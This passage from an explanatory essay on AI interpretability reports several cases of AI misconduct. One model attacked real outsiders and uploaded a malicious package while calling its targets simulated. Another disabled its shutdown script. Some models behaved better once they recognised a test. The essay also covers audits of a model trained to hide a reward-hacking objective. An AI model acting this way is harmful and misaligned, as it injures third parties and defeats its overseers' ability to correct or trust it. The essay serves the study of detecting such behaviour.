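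After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but the attack rate did not change. With all 16 edits, the model continued in all 25 replays. A true rate of 89% would produce that result about one time in twenty, so the rate may not be exactly 100%, but any effect of the facts was probably small.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, which repeated that the accounts belonged to real outsiders. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays, which is worrying after so plain an instruction. The other 22 replays help explain its behaviour because they show that a direct order in the summary could stop the model, and usually did, while facts that implied the same conclusion had no visible effect.

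### Judging an attack harmful and continuing it

A probe can find information in a layer that later layers never use. Mythos 5's correct answers may be a similar case. They show that the model could work out from the summary that a real person would suffer, but not that this conclusion influenced its next action. The question also changes the model's state by raising the subject of harm. When the models simply resumed the task without the question, only 11% to 57% of the replays with a continued attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

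Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

When Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human programmers have. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. They call this motivated reasoning, partly because every bad argument favoured the conclusion that let the task go on. On its own, that pattern is weaker evidence than it seems,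 because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for that conclusion had good arguments available and less need for bad ones.

Better evidence comes from questioning Mythos 5 after every turn of the replays with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence pointed the other way. Opus 5, which saw only Mythos 5's actions and their results, judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 replays, and in favour of a link in one.

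### What the activations added

Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5 while investigating a separate incident. A faulty test set-up had left the model connected to the internet, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. The researchers read its activations with natural language autoencoders and with the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The results weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state supported.

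Anthropic trusts this evidence less than it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. The autoencoders' output can include invented details, and the template lens only gives scores for single words. So although Anthropic could record any activation, it still relied mostly on what the model wrote.

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident separately, without the surrounding text. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in its reasoning. The copies had the same weights as the original, so the difference must have come from the surrounding text.

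The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the server was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

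UK AISI's edits were also quite explicit, but they had no such effect. Timing could be one reason. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of what was in scope immediately before the next action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. With one turn in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. In UK AISI's replays, the facts were in a summary at the start, and the model could then act for dozens of turns. Timing can't be the whole reason, though, because the order not to attack was in the same summary and usually worked.

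### Causes the replays exclude and causes they leave open

The replays are strong evidence that the attack wasn't caused by a simple lack of information or by an inability to recognise the harm. They also show that it wasn't a single chance result from that state. It could still have been specific to that state, since every replay began with an attack under way and a summary that listed further attack steps. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 new simulated scenarios, which start from a history of failed attempts at a security challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, so it doesn't need an attack already in progress to do this. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs, and each of the other six models did so in at most 8%.

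Momentum may still contribute, as Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests. The role of training is also unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic had access and found no single root cause. Its researchers saw biased reasoning in training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, and more alignment training reduced it.

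Another difficulty is that the replays were simulations, so a model that described its target as simulated was correct. The possibility that the results of its actions were simulated appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 9% of the replays of the incident. This low rate is reassuring, but it covers only written reasoning. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs on the 100 scenarios, its reasoning included a statement that the results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

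The newer Claude models attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the two investigations, describes a disagreement about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. Running the same scenarios more times won't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests, or a reliable way to suppress the suspicion inside the network.

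The replays also don't show how the network gets from the summary to a decision to carry on. They carefully measure how editing the text changes the next action, but treat everything in between as a black box.

### Searching for an objective that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, so explanations of it can't be checked against a known answer. Audits of deliberately altered models avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed, just as they do when they plant circuits to test circuit discovery. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a Claude model on invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models that score chatbots during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had seen only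 in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams tried to find the model's objective without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the one that could only send the model prompts failed. The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Because they had both the weights and the data, we can't tell which made the difference, and four teams is a small sample. But the training documents described the biases outright, so a team that found those documents could work out the objective without tracing any circuits.

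Later audits mostly used AI agents as the investigators. In an Anthropic study from July 2025, a single agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The success of the auditors who had a natural language autoencoder but no training data is the best evidence so far that looking inside the model helps. The autoencoder supplies a lead. An investigator who reads "the grader likes chocolate" in a description of an activation still has to confirm it by prompting the model, and doesn't need to know how the network stores the preference or acts on it.

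*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to generate many varied prompts. Tools for inspecting the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training would probably not come from documents describing it, so it may be harder to find than most of the planted ones.

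## How researchers account for the gap

Researchers disagree about why such complete access has produced so little understanding. If the problem is poor tools, better ones could close much of the gap within a few years, but if a large network has no short explanation, better tools will only produce longer explanations.

### Wrong units and weak tools

Cammarata blames the gap on the field's early choices. If superposition were the right account, a network could pack its features together in many ways that work almost equally well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron. Researchers would first have to untangle the activations with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and much of the field spent years doing so. Cammarata now thinks researchers could have studied the networks directly. He wants them to return to neurons and circuits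 and have AI agents test explanations on a large scale. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

Some of his evidence concerns tools that made neurons seem to do more unrelated jobs than they did. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron. In many of the passages that seemed unrelated, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the earlier text. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts may be a similar case. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both, which would mean it has one job instead of two. But people can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so this explanation needs to be tested with V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

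The same article quotes several critics. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Yet in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, his August 2025 reply to sceptics, he described the field's pace of innovation as incredible. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

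Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can understand most of a network's parts and still understand very few of its computations. Suppose they understand 90% of neurons, the gaps are scattered at random, and a computation uses 50 neurons. The chance that they understand all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers can often explain a computation without understanding a few of its neurons. But it also assumes that anyone who understands all 50 neurons understands how they work together, which is too optimistic.

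The card-shuffling networks are the best evidence that this assumption can fail. The two teams that first studied them described the individual neurons correctly, but neither worked out how the neurons combined. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question and says his findings are not a full solution. The findings also may not apply to the most capable commercial models because, as testingthewaters notes, the companies that build them do not publish their architectures.

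If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip a difficult and unreliable step. That would be an advance, but they would still be roughly where Jonas and Kording were with the chip. They would have meaningful parts but no account of the procedure those parts carry out.

### A missing theory of training

Other researchers think the finished network is hard to explain because nobody has a theory of how training produces it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that anyone who trains a network can record every weight and loss value at every step, and that engineers wrote the rule that changes the weights. They say the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because the data, architecture, task and learning rule interact in ways that nobody can yet calculate. Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error.

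Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call learning mechanics. As in physics, some of it would come from simple cases that people can solve exactly. One such case is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear step. The smallest has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into abx. Suppose it has to learn to multiply by s, so its loss is ½(s − ab)². If both weights start at the same small positive value and change in very small steps, their product u = ab grows at the rate

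du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is close to zero, it grows slowly and the network seems to learn nothing. Then u rises quickly and levels off at the target, s. Starting from u = 0.01, the network takes 0.95 units of time to get halfway to a target of 3, and 2.30 units to get halfway to a target of 1. Larger networks of this kind can learn several independent patterns in the same way, starting with the strongest. The formula predicts when each sudden improvement will come, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for the network that learned modular addition.

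Ordinary networks are not linear, so Simon and colleagues also rely on regularities in realistic ones. A model's loss falls along a simple curve as the model and its training data grow, and engineers use this curve to decide how to allocate computing power. They can also work out some training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. The researchers hope that theory will catch up with practice, as thermodynamics did after people had built steam engines.

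These successes concern averages over a whole model or training run. A curve that predicts the loss of a model with a trillion weights does not show how that model gets from Dallas to Austin. Simon and colleagues do not expect it to, since they want a theory that deliberately leaves out detail. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, with each field helping the other. They also expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, while interpretability researchers' most complete explanations so far are of small networks.

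Theory could help most in deciding what to look for. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), CarolusRenniusVitellius describes starting from a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete during training and the useful ones survive. The picture's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit, so CarolusRenniusVitellius came to see the definition as the main problem and suggests looking for parts that training keeps or discards together. If someone could make this idea precise, researchers could use training records to divide up a network without relying on which groupings a person finds readable. No one has yet tested the proposal on a large model.

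### Too much knowledge for a short description

Lillicrap and Kording's explanation offers the least hope of a short account of a trained network. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights hold what it has learned about the appearance of many kinds of object. They conclude that the code is much easier to understand than the trained network, and that people should explain such networks by their architecture, objective, learning rule and data.

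A simple calculation shows why this gap may be unavoidable. Suppose a network stores the birthplaces of a million people, each born in one of 1,000 towns, with no pattern to who was born where. Recording one birthplace takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so recording them all takes about 10 million bits, roughly the size of a 200,000-word book in plain text. No description that gives every birthplace correctly can be much shorter.

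Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related argument against mechanistic work in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Neuroscientists are having a similar debate about brains. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) suggests that complex behaviours may call for a new concept of "understanding", since many have proved hard to explain mechanistically.

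The Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian shows how good an explanation from the training data can be. The explanation that somebody translated the prompts but not the answers is short, fits the evidence and predicts which other prompts might cause trouble, all without mentioning neurons. But the researchers knew what to search for only because descriptions of the model's activations had mentioned Russian.

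In the birthplace example, the million facts cannot be compressed, but the procedure for using them might be. An explanation such as "the early layers recognise the name, a middle layer retrieves the town, and a later head copies it to the answer" would be useful even to someone who knew none of the birthplaces. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John is a procedure of this kind, because it works for names in general. Researchers have to measure how much of a large model consists of reusable procedures and how much of separate facts.

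Explaining the training recipe instead of the network has its own problems. The code may be short, but a large model's training data contain trillions of tokens, so the code and data together are no shorter than the weights. The recipe also doesn't fully determine the mechanism. When He and colleagues compared five language models that differed only in their random starting weights, two needed an extra attention head at the stricter threshold. Zhong and colleagues could switch a network from one method of addition to another by slightly changing its width, and nobody would have guessed from the code which width gives which method.

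Anthropic had the training recipe for Mythos 5 but still found no single root cause for the attacks.

### A shortage of skilled labour

A less philosophical explanation is that too few people are available for the amount of work. *Reverse engineering*, a page of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering networks full time. By Karpathy's round figures, a large language model has about four million neurons. If 150 people each studied one neuron an hour for 1,800 hours a year, they would need about 15 years to study a single model, and its makers would have replaced it long before then.

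Goodfire's AI agents already run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, and thousands of copies can work at once. Cammarata's optimism depends partly on such agents, since a catalogue of neurons is practical only if people do not have to write it.

But in some of the hardest cases, researchers had enough labour and lacked an idea. A computer lesioned every transistor in Jonas and Kording's chip, and the card-shuffling networks were small enough to run on every possible input. Researchers who studied multiplication saw no structure until somebody put the numbers in a different order. Agents might supply ideas too, and trying many of them quickly would help, but researchers would then need a way to tell which were right.

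Careless checking does more harm when agents produce explanations faster. Suppose agents propose 10,000 explanations, of which 100 are true. A test that accepts 80% of the true ones and, at the customary 5% threshold, 5% of the false ones would accept 80 true explanations and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the accepted explanations would be true. A stricter test that still accepts 80% of the true ones but only 0.1% of the false ones would accept 80 true explanations and about 10 false ones. By the formula from He and colleagues, the stricter test needs at least 2.3 times as many trials. Agents can easily run that many, so for chance errors they help with checking as much as with proposing.

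More runs and more workers don't help when the test itself is flawed. If a test scores descriptions of a random network as highly as descriptions of a trained one, running it a million times will not fix it. If a patch works through a hidden pathway, every agent that tries it will get the same misleading result. When several explanations pass every available test, more workers will probably find more such explanations.

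Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups analysed the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Their disagreement was a useful warning that the answer depended on the method. A thousand copies of one model would probably make similar choices and might agree for that reason alone. Copies may also share a weakness in judging evidence. When Goel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to use the usual passages to identify which of several similar features affected an answer, it did little better than guessing.

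Checks that don't rely on anyone's judgement suit agents better. The compact proofs for the card-shuffling networks are one example, because a false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy, however persuasive it is. So far, such proofs work only for small networks. Planted circuits, random controls and predictions about unfamiliar prompts are easier to scale but less conclusive.

### Why two laboratories changed course

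Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have moved away from full reverse-engineering. A team might do this because the goal is too hard, because its work does not require it, or because success would come too late to be useful. Only the first reason would do much to explain why networks are hard to understand, so the teams' stated reasons matter.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Nanda, described its change of approach. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It then picks a proxy task, a smaller problem with a measurable result that researchers can study on current models. It tries simple methods first, including some that don't look inside the network.

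The team adopted its new approach partly because near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also says the team can't rule out success with more time and investment, and that the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have more impact.

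Much of the case for pragmatic interpretability is that useful work often doesn't need a full explanation of the model. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded its activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this single subtraction was enough, and the ambitious methods contributed nothing.

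The 8% result shows that the 0% result was misleading, which was the important thing to know before releasing the model. But it doesn't measure how the model behaves in real use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested and may have changed other things too.

In DeepMind's own example, researchers found an explanation that predicted a model's behaviour without examining any of its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting where it could disable a script that was going to shut it down. It sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and shut down. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

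This worked because the model had written out the relevant reasoning. A year later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that researchers can rely on this less and less. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's team has therefore moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of incidents like the attacks by Mythos 5.

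Lindsey also cites the difficulty of obtaining a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but time pressure is a bigger factor than it was for DeepMind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier hoped that interpretability would succeed before models became too powerful. A team that already has incidents to investigate can't wait for a full account, even if it believes one exists. The team still does some basic science, including describing how models think at several levels of abstraction. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion that individual components are the wrong level for a short explanation, but doesn't confirm it.

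Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One reason for caution is that the training of natural language autoencoders does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Such a monitor can be useful for flagging possible problems that people then check, but it is much less safe to treat the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong.

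The laboratories' record is fairly good evidence that full reverse-engineering is hard with current methods, because both teams had strong researchers, large computing budgets and complete access to frontier models. The record is weak evidence that the goal is impossible, since neither team claims that and both would have had reasons to change course even if progress had been somewhat faster.

One commenter on DeepMind's post objected to the change, arguing that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would change. The team had anticipated this kind of objection. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they think some researchers should do it and that too many already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that when interpretability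 has to compete with simpler methods on a measured task, the work that scores well survives, and this may not be the work that produces understanding.

DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good answer to that complaint. For months the team made its autoencoders better at copying activations without learning whether the results were of any use. A perfect copy would have been very useful, but nobody could say how much a slightly better one helped. Testing the autoencoders on practical tasks soon gave clearer answers.

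Good results on a task can still mislead researchers. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to statements such as "I should lie now". It could get full marks on a test but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the team does not explain how anyone would notice that a task had stopped measuring what they cared about.

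The audit of the Claude model with a hidden objective tests whether investigators can discover a model's objective. DeepMind presents it as a direct test of understanding, but a team could succeed without learning anything about how the network pursued its objective, because the training documents revealed the biases.
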